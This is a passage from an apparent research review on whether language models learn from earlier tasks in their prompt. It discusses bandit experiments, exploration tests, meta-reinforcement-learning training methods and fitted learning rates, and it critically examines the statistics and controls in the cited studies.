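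Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a small 12-layer transformer, which has the architecture of a language model but was trained from scratch on synthetic tasks. They kept the prompt length fixed and changed only the angle between the tasks. Earlier tasks reduced the error when the angle was small and increased it when the angle was large.

One way to check for copying is to calculate how well a model that only copied would do. In *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection* (2025), language models saw up to 100 solved tasks, each pairing a description of a problem with the best value of one setting, and had to predict the best value for a new problem. One baseline ignored the new problem and took the geometric mean of the earlier answers. Models with 7 to 32 billion weights performed much like the baselines, and only a model with 72 billion weights consistently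 did better. The largest model was therefore not just repeating a typical answer, but it could have beaten the average by copying from the most similar earlier problem. The models made only one guess per problem, so the experiment did not test whether they learned faster.

### When a bad start looks like fast learning

Li and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on sorting news stories into four topics. The prompt contained either topic examples alone or topic examples preceded by an equal number of unrelated examples about whether a film review was positive.

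| Examples per task | Accuracy with topic examples only | Accuracy after sentiment examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| 19 | 66.8% | 68.4% |

As topic examples were added, Qwen's accuracy rose by about ten points when sentiment examples came first and fell by about seven without them. But Qwen started fifteen points lower with the sentiment examples, and most of the rise was recovery from that bad start. The slope alone therefore doesn't show that the sentiment examples made it learn faster. The number of sentiment examples also grew with the number of topic examples, so the rows don't show one learner improving over successive trials after the same earlier material.

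When Li and colleagues returned to the sentiment task after one example of each kind, Qwen's accuracy had dropped from 93.4% to 47.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Part of the problem may have been that Qwen sometimes answered with a news topic instead of a sentiment label. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of examples into three parts: which answers are possible, what format they take, and how well the model tells the right answer from the others. Only the third is close to what people usually mean by learning the task.

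### The controls a decisive test needs

Comparing a prompt of related tasks with an empty prompt doesn't separate the different effects that earlier text can have. A better comparison uses the same number of examples from unrelated tasks, in the same layout and of about the same length. Any remaining advantage of related tasks then can't come from the layout or the amount of text. It could still come from copying, so it helps to vary how closely the related tasks resemble the new one. *Contrast Matters* (2026) similarly concludes that, in models trained further on prompts with examples, contrast within a prompt separates in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels.

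The first guesses should also be equal. Using families of tasks that have the same average and differ only in noise or variability is one way to ensure this. For example, the tasks could involve machines that each have a fixed level, with levels spread around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, as the prompt states in every condition. In one family, single readings scatter around a machine's level with a standard deviation of 10, and in the other with a standard deviation of 100. Before any reading from a new machine, the best guess is 500 in both families. After one reading of 600, Bayes' rule gives 599 in the low-noise family and 550 in the noisy one. A learner that only copies or averages earlier outputs should treat the two families the same, since their outputs have the same average. A consistent difference in the model's second guesses would therefore be good evidence that it had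 learned how to respond to data.

The order of the earlier tasks should vary from run to run. If the same task always comes last, a model might seem to improve because that task is easy or because it resembles the one before it. The new task should also sometimes appear in a new format, such as a short story after a series of number lists. If the effect disappears when the format changes, it probably came from the format.

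| Control | Studies that use it |
|---|---|
| Same number of examples from less related tasks | Li and colleagues, by changing the angle between tasks; Coda-Forno and colleagues, with exam questions from other subjects |
| Equal first guesses, from families that differ only in noise or variability | Zhu and colleagues in part, with test tasks that have the same centre but differ in how often extreme ones occur |
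| Varied task order | Zhu and colleagues; Li and colleagues; *EvaLearn*, which randomises the problems in each sequence |
| New surface format | Li and colleagues in part, since the labels change between sentiment and topics |

Measuring first guesses separately is easier than making them equal, and it can still be informative. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) measures them in a transformer trained for the experiment, using prompts that present two simple subtasks before a task that combines them. Early in training, the network could solve the combined task after a few examples of it, even though it had not learned the subtasks. Later, it could solve the combined task without any examples of it. Testing accuracy only late in the prompt would have missed most of this change.

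Another approach is to specify the rival learners and calculate what each would predict from the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues did this for a purpose-trained transformer, changing the earlier datasets while keeping the new task's data fixed. The transformer's predictions were much closer to correct inference than to the predictions of a learner that pooled all the data. The same method would suit the falling lines, because their true distribution is known. One could calculate the error at every trial for a copier, a pooler and a hierarchical learner, and see whose errors a language model's most resemble.

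## Whether exploration strategies change with experience in the prompt

A number-prediction task can't show how a model explores, because the model doesn't choose which examples it sees. Partly for this reason, Coda-Forno and colleagues also had GPT-3 play slot machines.

### Two machines and several ways to play

In a two-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. After each pull, she sees only the chosen machine's payout. She has to balance exploring (trying the machine she knows less about) against exploiting (playing the one that looks better).

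Regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best option. *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on making language models explore more, gives a formula for T trials that amounts to

regret = T · μ* − E[μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)]

where μ* is the average payout of the best machine, μ(t) is the average payout of the machine chosen on trial t, and E means the expected value. If one machine averages 6 points and the other −2, every pull of the worse one adds 8 points of regret, even when it happens to pay well.

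Suppose the player now estimates machine A's average at 5 points and machine B's at 4. She has tried A often, so her belief about it has a standard deviation of only 2, compared with 6 for B. A greedy player chooses A because it has the higher estimate. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) player adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. If the bonus is one standard deviation, A scores 7 and B scores 10, so she chooses B.

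Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. The player draws one random value from her belief about each machine and plays the machine with the higher value. Here she would choose B about 44% of the time. Her choices become less random as she learns more. If both standard deviations fell to 1 and the estimates stayed the same, she would choose B only 24% of the time.

### GPT-3 in five casinos

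Coda-Forno and colleagues told GPT-3 that it was visiting casinos, each with two machines, and that one machine in each pair was better. In each of 500 simulations, GPT-3 played ten trials in each of five casinos, and the payouts from earlier casinos stayed in the prompt. The researchers drew each machine's average payout from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8. Single payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 5.7.

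One advantage of this design over the falling lines is that experience can't improve the first choice in a new casino, because nothing yet distinguishes the two machines. That choice adds 4.5 points of regret on average for any player. Any benefit from earlier casinos has to come from how the player responds to payouts in the new one.

In the first casino, GPT-3's regret fell over the first four trials and then levelled off. GPT-3 did worse than both a greedy algorithm and a UCB algorithm. After four casinos, it matched the greedy algorithm and did only slightly worse than UCB.

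As with the functions, Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted a regression to the trial-by-trial results. The coefficient was −0.221 for trial number and −0.031 for casino number, both give or take 0.012. These seem to be in standard deviations rather than points of regret, because the printed intervals and test statistics are almost exactly what 25,000 trials would give if regret, trial number and casino number had all been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If so, casino number accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in regret from trial to trial. Much of that variation is luck, such as how far apart the two machines happen to be, so a low figure doesn't mean the improvement from casino to casino was negligible. But it was a good deal smaller than the improvement within a casino.

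### What GPT-3 expected the machines to pay

Before each casino, the experimenters prompted GPT-3 five times, at a temperature of one, to predict a machine's reward. Before the first casino, the predictions had a mean of 545 points and a standard deviation of 6,359. By the end, the mean was 6.5 and the standard deviation was 4.4. The true mean was 0 and the true standard deviation was 8.

The drop from 545 to 6.5 is probably less dramatic than it looks. When the standard deviation is nearly twelve times the mean, a few enormous answers can account for most of the mean, so GPT-3's typical answer may have been quite ordinary. GPT-3 clearly learned the scale of the payouts, but its final answers were still too high and varied less than the machines did.

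GPT-3's own choices may explain some of the excess. The better of two machines pays 4.5 points on average, so a player who usually finds it will see higher payouts, on average, than machines give overall.

### Reading a strategy from choices

To find out whether GPT-3's strategy had changed as well as its expectations, Coda-Forno and colleagues borrowed a method from the psychologist Samuel Gershman. It predicts each choice from three features of the situation:

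P(choose A) = Φ(w₁ · V + w₂ · RU + w₃ · V/TU)

V is the value difference, A's estimated average minus B's. RU is the relative uncertainty, A's standard deviation minus B's. TU is the total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. In the example above, V is 1, RU is −4 and V/TU is about 0.16. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50% and larger numbers giving probabilities closer to 100%.

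The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ describe how the player chooses. If only w₁ is nonzero, she follows Boltzmann exploration, usually picking the machine with the higher estimate but making random errors, which are rarer when the estimates are far apart. Adding a positive w₂ makes her favour the more uncertain machine, which gives a noisy version of UCB. Thompson sampling corresponds to a w₃ of 1 with the other weights at zero. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fitted a model of this kind to the choices of known algorithms and found patterns that matched their rules, so the method can identify strategies under good conditions.

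Coda-Forno and colleagues also let each weight change with casino number.

| Feature | Weight | Change with casino number |
|---|---|---|
| Value difference (V) | +0.307 | +0.128 |
| Relative uncertainty (RU) | −0.160 | +0.046 |

GPT-3 tended to choose the machine with the higher estimated reward, and this tendency grew from casino to casino. It also tended to avoid the more uncertain machine, which a UCB player would favor. This second tendency weakened slightly.

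The paper does not specify how the casinos were numbered in the regression, so it is unclear how far the negative weight on relative uncertainty weakened. If the numbers were plain counts from 1 to 5, the weight would be slightly above zero by the fifth casino. If they were rescaled, as they seem to have been in the analysis of regret, it would still be around −0.10. The weight on the value difference at least doubles either way.

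The figures for the scaled value difference, V/TU, are inconsistent. Both the preprint and the published version of Coda-Forno and colleagues' paper give a weight of −0.400, an interval of ±0.025 and a z value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −5.4, but that weight and interval would give a z value of about −31. If the interval and z value are correct, the weight is nearer −0.07. The term is best left out of any argument about what GPT-3 was doing.

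### Could a fixed strategy produce the same result?

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that earlier casinos changed GPT-3's learning strategy. They take V, RU and TU from an ideal learner, a program that updates its beliefs about each machine by Bayes' rule, rather than from GPT-3's own estimates, which nobody can observe. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, a study of human players, calculates these features the same way. But the ideal learner starts every casino with the same prior, while Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment indicates that GPT-3's prior was changing.

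A change in a player's prior can look like a change in strategy. Suppose a player is purely greedy, and the first machine she tries pays 4 points. With the variances in this experiment, the learning rate on a first payout is 64/96, or two thirds. If she expected 0 points from each machine, her estimate rises to 2.7 for the tried machine and stays at 0 for the untried one, so she plays the same machine again. If she expected 6.5 points from each, her estimate falls to 4.8 for the tried machine and stays at 6.5 for the untried one, so she switches.

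She has followed the same greedy rule in both cases. But if the ideal learner's prior mean is 0, the regression counts the switch as a choice of the machine with the lower value and higher uncertainty, and so raises the weight on uncertainty. If GPT-3's expectations drifted from about 0 to 6.5, it could therefore appear to lose its aversion to uncertainty without changing its exploration strategy.

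Less noisy choices could explain the other change. The weights in this kind of regression are relative to the amount of unexplained variation in the choices. If that variation halves, every weight doubles, although the relative influence of each factor on the player's choices stays the same.

Because GPT-3 ran at a temperature of zero, the noise came from whatever affected its choices apart from the three features, such as the letters naming the machines, and not from random sampling. The experimenters had already excluded I and U because they caused biases, and they shuffled the order in which the question named the machines. If letters and order affected GPT-3's choices less after it had seen more casinos, it would look greedier.

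Lower noise alone can't explain both changes, though, because it would have made the negative weight on uncertainty more negative, and the weight moved the other way. A shift in the prior together with lower noise could explain both, and so could a real change of strategy.

GPT-3's stated expectations don't fit its choices very well either. A player who expected 545 points from each machine would be disappointed by any ordinary payout and would try the other machine straight away. GPT-3 should then have appeared to favor uncertain machines more in the first casino than in later ones. The fitted weights suggest the opposite, so its answers about rewards may not reflect the expectations behind its choices.

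One could simulate a greedy player whose prior shifts as GPT-3's seemed to, then fit the same regression to its choices, but the paper reports no such test. If the regression weights changed in the same way, the argument for a new strategy would be much weaker. The safest conclusion is that, after playing in other casinos, GPT-3 more reliably chose the machine that an ideal learner would have rated higher.

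### The 2024 tests of exploration

Becoming greedier helped GPT-3 partly because greed had little downside in these casinos. The two averages differed by 9 points in a typical pair, the noise was smaller than that, and the game ended after ten trials. Greed does more harm in harder and longer bandits.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023. The main bandit problem had five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Runs usually lasted 100 rounds. Each run had only one bandit problem, so the models had no earlier tasks to draw on.

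The experimenters varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it summarized each button's results instead of listing every round, and whether it asked the model to reason in writing before choosing. They counted the runs in which the model never pressed the best button in the second half. A model that has stopped pressing the best button can't recover by playing longer, because it gets no further evidence about that button.

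| Player | Runs without the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% |
| GPT-4, written reasoning only | 50% |
| GPT-4, all three | 30% |
| GPT-4, all three, with a second reminder to reason | 0% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% |

Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only with its last prompt in the table. The differences among the other prompts are uncertain because each had only ten runs, but the successful prompt was also tested in 40 longer runs of 200 rounds each, with a failure rate of 3%. Replacing the summary with the full list of rounds raised the failure rate to 12%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

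Some prompts required GPT-4 to give a probability for each button instead of choosing one. This prevented the model from abandoning the best button, but it kept pressing all five at similar rates and made little use of the results of earlier presses.

On an easier problem with four buttons and a larger gap between their average rewards, GPT-4 played nearly greedily and earned high rewards with most of the prompts, and the greedy algorithm also did well. Low regret on an easy bandit is therefore poor evidence of good exploration. Training language models on bandits lowers their regret, but *When Greedy Wins* (2025) similarly questions whether this means they have learned a robust exploration strategy.

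These results concern old models, but some newer models also explore weakly. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models without an explicit instruction to explore often settled early on a worse machine. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggested putting examples of exploratory behaviour in the prompt, which would be close to a test of meta-in-context learning. They also thought further training might be necessary, and several groups have since tried it.

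### Training models to use their earlier attempts

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Normally each attempt at a task, or episode, is rewarded separately, so the model gets no reward for using one attempt to gather information for the next. Training across episodes gives the model several attempts in a row, keeps the earlier ones in its context, and rewards early actions when later attempts succeed.

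Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, call their version LaMer. A model gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle, always from the same starting position, and stops when it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the context for its next attempt. The training signal for an action is the reward from the current attempt plus the discounted rewards from later ones:

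return = reward now + 0.6 × reward from the next attempt + 0.36 × reward from the one after

Suppose a model has three attempts at a task, success is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.6 per attempt. If the model succeeds on 40% of its attempts and learns nothing from its failures, its expected return is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.36 × 0.144, or about 0.60. A model that always fails the first time but learns enough to be sure of succeeding the second time also has a return of 0.60. With a higher discount factor, exploring first would give the higher return.

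Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, in three environments. In Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets, in Minesweeper it avoids hidden mines, and in WebShop it looks for a product on a simulated shopping site. They trained the strongest comparison model on the same number of attempts, but rewarded each attempt separately, using a method called GiGPO. The figures below are success rates in per cent.

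| Model and number of attempts | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first attempt | 6.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GiGPO, first attempt | 41.6 | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| GiGPO, within three attempts | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4 | 44.1 | 67.8 |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but was far more likely to solve a failed task on the second. Based on the published success rates, LaMer solved about 52% of its failed WebShop tasks on the second attempt, compared with about 5% for GiGPO. In Minesweeper, the figures are about 40% and 6%. The comparison slightly favors LaMer, because a model that fails more tasks on the first attempt has some easier ones left for the second, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

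A model can also succeed on a second attempt simply by doing something different. Jiang and colleagues found that GiGPO training made the model's attempts much more alike, while LaMer preserved more variety. Some of the recovery could therefore come from variety rather than from anything the model learned by failing. But the content of the context does matter. In Sokoban, models that trained and played with only their reflections in memory reached 56.4%, while those with only the record of their moves reached 34.8%.

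### Unseen games and unfamiliar opponents

A model trained on one kind of puzzle can learn a good routine for that puzzle and need little from its context. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, therefore tested models on games that were absent from training. Their method, ORBIT, trained models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors. The reward was the number of successes over three episodes of the same game instance. The test games were mazes, where the model sees only the adjacent squares, and Mastermind, where it must find a secret code.

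For the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, success rates in the third episode were as follows.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Same five games, each episode rewarded separately | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

In Mastermind, ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, but ORBIT more than doubled the success rate. On average across both games, a larger model with 14 billion weights roughly matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025.

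In Mastermind, much of the improvement could come from remembering facts about the particular code, with no change in how the model searches. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities, and it stays the same in all three episodes. A model with three guesses per episode therefore has nine guesses at the same code if it keeps track of the clues.

Lin and colleagues come closer to measuring exploration by counting the new squares a model visited in a maze after failing. In the second episode, the untrained model visited 1.64 new squares on average, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning visited 4.11, and ORBIT visited 4.69. So about four fifths of the increase from the untrained model to ORBIT came with ordinary reinforcement learning, which never rewarded one episode for helping another.

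Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the training signal again and added opponents. Their model earns the improvement from one episode to the next. Over three episodes with results R₁, R₂ and R₃, these rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so only the last result counts, and the model loses nothing by using the earlier episodes to probe. (This is exact only without discounting. With the factor of 0.6 used in the experiments, the first result keeps a weight of 0.4.) In tic-tac-toe and in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the model faced one opponent for a whole set of episodes and had to work out that opponent's habits.

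In tic-tac-toe, MAGE reached a 67.2% success rate in the final episode, against 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. The poker result is uninformative, because GiGPO also reached the highest score of 65.6% and an untrained model with a suitable prompt scored 64.8%. In WebShop, MAGE rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth, but this measure counts whether the model has succeeded at least once so far, so it cannot fall with more attempts.

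The advantage of training across episodes seems real but not yet very stable, because results depend heavily on the set-up. LaMer beat GiGPO by 14 points in WebShop in its own paper, but Yang and colleagues found it 9 points behind. The order also reversed between the two papers in Sokoban. Both groups started from Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, and other settings also differed.

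### What the weights hold and what the context adds

Training across episodes gives a model a new tendency to probe, reflect and try something else after a failure. Once training is over, any change between the first attempt and the third must come from the context or from chance.

LaMer's WebShop results roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of earlier attempts in the context. Training raised success on the first attempt, when the context held no earlier attempts, from 1.4% to 67.8%. Two further attempts raised it to 89.1% with no change in the weights. This second gain also depends on training, since the untrained model improved only from 1.4% to 2.3% over three attempts. Training thus gave the model an ability to benefit from the particular failures in its context.

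A more direct control would delete the record of the first attempt before the trained model makes its second, or replace it with a record from a different puzzle. Any remaining success would come from the weights and from trying again. The main experiments with LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE compare training signals and forms of memory but do not include this control.

Even a clear result would not show meta-in-context learning, because another attempt at the same maze, or another game against the same opponent, belongs to the same task, and the model can directly use what it found out. MAGE comes nearest to a change of strategy caused by context, since the model has to adjust its play to an opponent it has only just met. But one of the reflections that Yang and colleagues print recommends opening in the centre square, which is sound advice in tic-tac-toe against any opponent.

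One could test whether the context changes how a model explores by keeping a trained model's weights fixed and showing it several completed mazes with different layouts. Detours would have helped in one condition and wasted moves in the other. The number of new squares the model then visited in an unfamiliar maze would show whether it had learned how much to explore, because knowing the earlier layouts would not help it find the way.

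## Whether models adjust how strongly they react to new evidence

In the egg example, the learning rate fell with every egg because the farm's average stayed the same, so an old egg was as informative as a new one. If the average changes over time, old eggs become less informative, and a learner who keeps lowering her rate ends up with an outdated estimate. How much she should react to the latest egg then depends on how fast farms' averages change, which she could learn from earlier farms.

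### A farm whose average drifts

Suppose a farm's average shifts between one egg and the next by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of q. Single eggs still scatter around the current average with a variance of 25. Each egg reduces the learner's uncertainty and each shift adds q back. After enough eggs these effects balance, and her prior variance before each egg settles at the value P that satisfies

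P = 25P/(P + 25) + q

The first term on the right is the variance left over after an egg. The learning rate is P/(P + 25), as before.

| Drift variance q | Settled prior variance P | Steady learning rate | Move after an egg 10 grams too heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 grams |
| 25 | 40.5 | 0.62 | 6.2 grams |

With a rate of 0.18, the last ten eggs carry about 86% of the weight in the estimate. With a rate of 0.62, the last two carry about 85%.

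Using the wrong rate makes the learner's estimates less accurate. On the slowly drifting farm, a rate of 0.62 raises the expected squared error after each egg from 4.5 to 11.4. On the other farm, a rate of 0.18 raises it from 15.5 to about 53. She would do better there using the latest egg's weight as her estimate, which gives an error of 25.

Engineers call this rule a Kalman filter. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out that only the ratios between the variances matter. If the noise variance rose to 625 and the drift variance rose to 25, the steady rate would still be 0.18, so erratic outcomes alone are no reason to learn faster. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, emphasise that a learner has to estimate both the noise and the speed of change, called volatility, from the same outcomes.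 The learner's estimate of one affects the estimate of the other.

Sudden changes call for the same caution. Suppose a player has two slot machines, A and B, one of which wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. She is 95% sure that A is the better one, and then A loses twice in a row. If the machines never swap, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 83% after the first loss and 54% after the second, so she should stay with A. If there is a one in ten chance of a swap before each trial, her confidence drops to 61% after the first loss, so she should still stay with A, but it drops to 26% after the second, and she should then move to B.

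### Reading a learning rate from choices

When a learner states her estimate after every observation, anyone can calculate her learning rate from the numbers. When she only chooses between machines, researchers have to infer it. The usual method is to fit the Rescorla–Wagner model, an old model of learning from psychology, which updates the value of the chosen machine by

new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

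where α is the learning rate. A second formula turns the values into choices:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The inverse temperature β controls how consistently the player picks the machine with the higher value. Researchers fit the model by finding the α and β that make the observed choices most probable. Many also allow separate learning rates for payouts above and below what the player expected.

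The two parameters can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a win counts as 1 and both values start at 0. After one win, a player with α = 0.25 and β = 8 repeats her choice 88% of the time, and so does a player with α = 0.5 and β = 4. After a second win, the first player repeats it 97% of the time and the second 95%. Telling these players apart takes a lot of data, and any habit the model leaves out will distort the estimates of both parameters.

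A good fit also does not show that a language model computes prediction errors internally. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied the tendency of Llama models to reuse the grammatical structure of a sentence they have just read. Earlier work found more reuse after surprising sentences, which suggests that errors drive the updating. Zhou and colleagues found an error signal in vectors extracted from the models' internal states, but adding those vectors to a new run did not reproduce the error-driven pattern.

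### Gains, losses and who made the choice

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) fitted learning rates to Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. In the first experiment, Claude played 24 times in each of four casinos, in random order. Each casino had two machines. A win paid 50 cents and a loss paid nothing.

The fitted rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected payouts and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. If Claude valued a machine at 25 cents, a win would raise the value to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. Experiments with people have found a weaker form of the same asymmetry.

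In the second experiment, Claude also saw what the machine it had rejected would have paid. The asymmetry reversed for that machine, so Claude reacted more to bad news than to good news. The third experiment mixed Claude's own plays with trials in which "someone else" had played. Claude's learning rates for its own plays were 0.35 for good news and 0.08 for bad news, but a single rate for both kinds of news was enough to describe how it learned from the other player's results.

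A payout of one point had a different effect depending on who had pulled the lever. This shows that how a model learns can depend on how the prompt frames a problem, but it doesn't show that earlier tasks changed how the model learns. In the second and third experiments, each casino had its own prompt, so there was no earlier task to learn from. The four casinos in the first experiment shared a prompt, but Schubert and colleagues fitted one pair of rates to each whole run, so we can't tell from this whether the rates changed as Claude gained experience.

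Much of the pattern might also have a simpler explanation, which is that a player tends to repeat her own choices whatever happens. She will then seem to react little to her losses or to good news about the machine she rejected. When someone else plays, she has no choice of her own to repeat. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) distinguishes this kind of repetition from a bias toward good news in its simulations. Schubert and colleagues compared models that differ only in their learning rates, although they acknowledge that some other process could be responsible.

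They also trained small transformers from scratch to win at these tasks, and the same three patterns appeared. These networks outperformed both Claude and the human players, so uneven learning rates may be a sensible strategy in such games.

### Trouble with mistakes

In the simulations on choice hysteresis, agents evolved higher average learning rates in volatile settings. The researchers think that success in the most volatile settings depended on paying attention to negative feedback. Language models seem to have particular trouble paying attention to it.

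In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), models classified short texts, such as questions from bank customers. After guessing each label, they were told only whether the guess was right. The guess and the feedback then went into the prompt for later texts.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B learned well when the prompt contained only their correct past guesses, but did not learn effectively when it contained all of them. In the banking task with 77 labels, Qwen's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% when each prompt included a random tenth of its correct past guesses. Removing or inverting the feedback eliminated nearly all of the gain, so the models were not just becoming familiar with the subject matter.

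With 77 labels, a wrong guess rules out only one, so a good learner would also gain far more from successes than from failures. But these models did worse when reminded of their failures, which a good learner would not. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models are limited in how well they can learn from mistakes without reasoning in writing. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones generally did better. But all the models in the study are now old, and the task offers little to learn from a mistake, whereas a loss is as informative as a win when there are two options that win 80% and 20% of the time.

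### Two planets that trade places

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models from late 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2) play a game of this kind. On each trial, the model chose planet E or planet V and gained or lost 100 gold coins. The prompt contained every earlier choice and outcome, and the model had to answer with a single letter.

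The game had three hidden states. In one, planet E won 80% of the time and planet V 20%. In another, both won 50% of the time, and in the third, V won 80% of the time. The state changed once at least seven of the model's last ten choices were the target planet, or after 16 trials otherwise. The target was the better planet or, in the tied state, the planet that had been worse before the tie.

On the fixed schedule, the states repeated in the order E better, tie, V better. On the random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials on each schedule.

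After a win, all three models repeated their choice more than 93% of the time (psychologists call this win-stay). The table shows how often they switched after a loss, how many trials in a row they kept choosing the previously better planet after a change, and how much expected reward they lost after a change.

| Player and schedule | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Regret after a change (coins) | Total wins |
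|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| Humans | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

A player choosing at random would win 125 times on either schedule, since the two planets' chances always average 50%. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 won fewer times than that. The rules penalize slow learners, because a state ends early only when the player is choosing the target, so a player who keeps choosing the wrong planet stays in the same state for all 16 trials.

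A low lose-shift rate isn't necessarily a fault, as the example of the two machines shows. Humans switched about twice as often after a loss as Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 did, yet Gemini-3 had slightly lower regret than humans on the random schedule, though this comparison is loose because the human results aren't divided by schedule. DeepSeek's rate is much harder to defend. If it switched after 3.5% of losses regardless of what came before, it would still be on the same planet after ten straight losses 70% of the time.

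Wang and colleagues conclude that random transitions made the models more persistent and reduced their regret. Much of this may come from how the schedules differ. On the random schedule, a state in which E is better can lead to the tie and then back to itself. As a result, in about a quarter of the periods that count towards perseveration and regret, the best planet is the same as in the last such period, and staying with it is correct. This never happens on the fixed schedule. The perseveration count must also continue until the model first picks the other planet, even if the state changes again, since the averages are 20 and 27 trials and no state lasts more than 16.

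The same quarter could account for most of the fall in regret for two of the models. If the models had their fixed-schedule regret whenever the best planet changed and none when it stayed the same, Gemini-3's regret would fall from 403 to 303 coins and GPT-5.2's from 459 to 344. The measured values were 317 and 369. DeepSeek's regret fell to 460, well below the 609 calculated the same way, so something else must have helped it.

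### What the fitted rates can show

Wang and colleagues fitted two models to the choices. The simpler one has separate learning rates for gains and losses. The other also updates the estimated value of the planet the player did not choose, as though it had produced the opposite outcome. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the fixed schedule and the number after it is for the random one.

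| Model | Gain rate | Loss rate | Inverse temperature | Gain rate when both planets update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.421 → 0.143 | 0.026 → 0.030 | 3.3 → 7.5 | 0.469 → 0.521 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.250 → 0.252 | 0.260 → 0.259 | 7.4 → 8.5 | 0.369 → 0.381 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.202 → 0.182 | 0.117 → 0.112 | 5.9 → 7.0 | 0.262 → 0.257 |

Under the simpler formula, the gain rates of Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 barely differ between schedules. GPT-5.2's drop of 0.020 is within the uncertainty of the estimates. DeepSeek's gain rate falls by two thirds under one formula and rises under the other, so the direction of the change depends on which formula the researchers use.

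The schedules use the same rule for when to change state and differ only in how predictable the next state is, so this result is not good evidence that language models fail to adjust their learning rates to volatility. A perfect player would use the fixed cycle to predict the next state, which is different from reacting more strongly to each outcome. On the random schedule, the best planet sometimes stays the same across a tie, so there may even be slightly less reason to react strongly. The timing of changes also depends on the player's own choices, so a model that adapts quickly faces more frequent changes than one that adapts slowly.

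The prompt also states, on both schedules, that the better planet may change multiple times. The models therefore did not have to discover that it could change, although they could still have learned how often it did. That learning might appear as a difference between early and late trials, but the fits use one set of rates for each whole run, so they cannot show it. Each prompt contained only one game, so even a clear difference would not have been meta-in-context learning.

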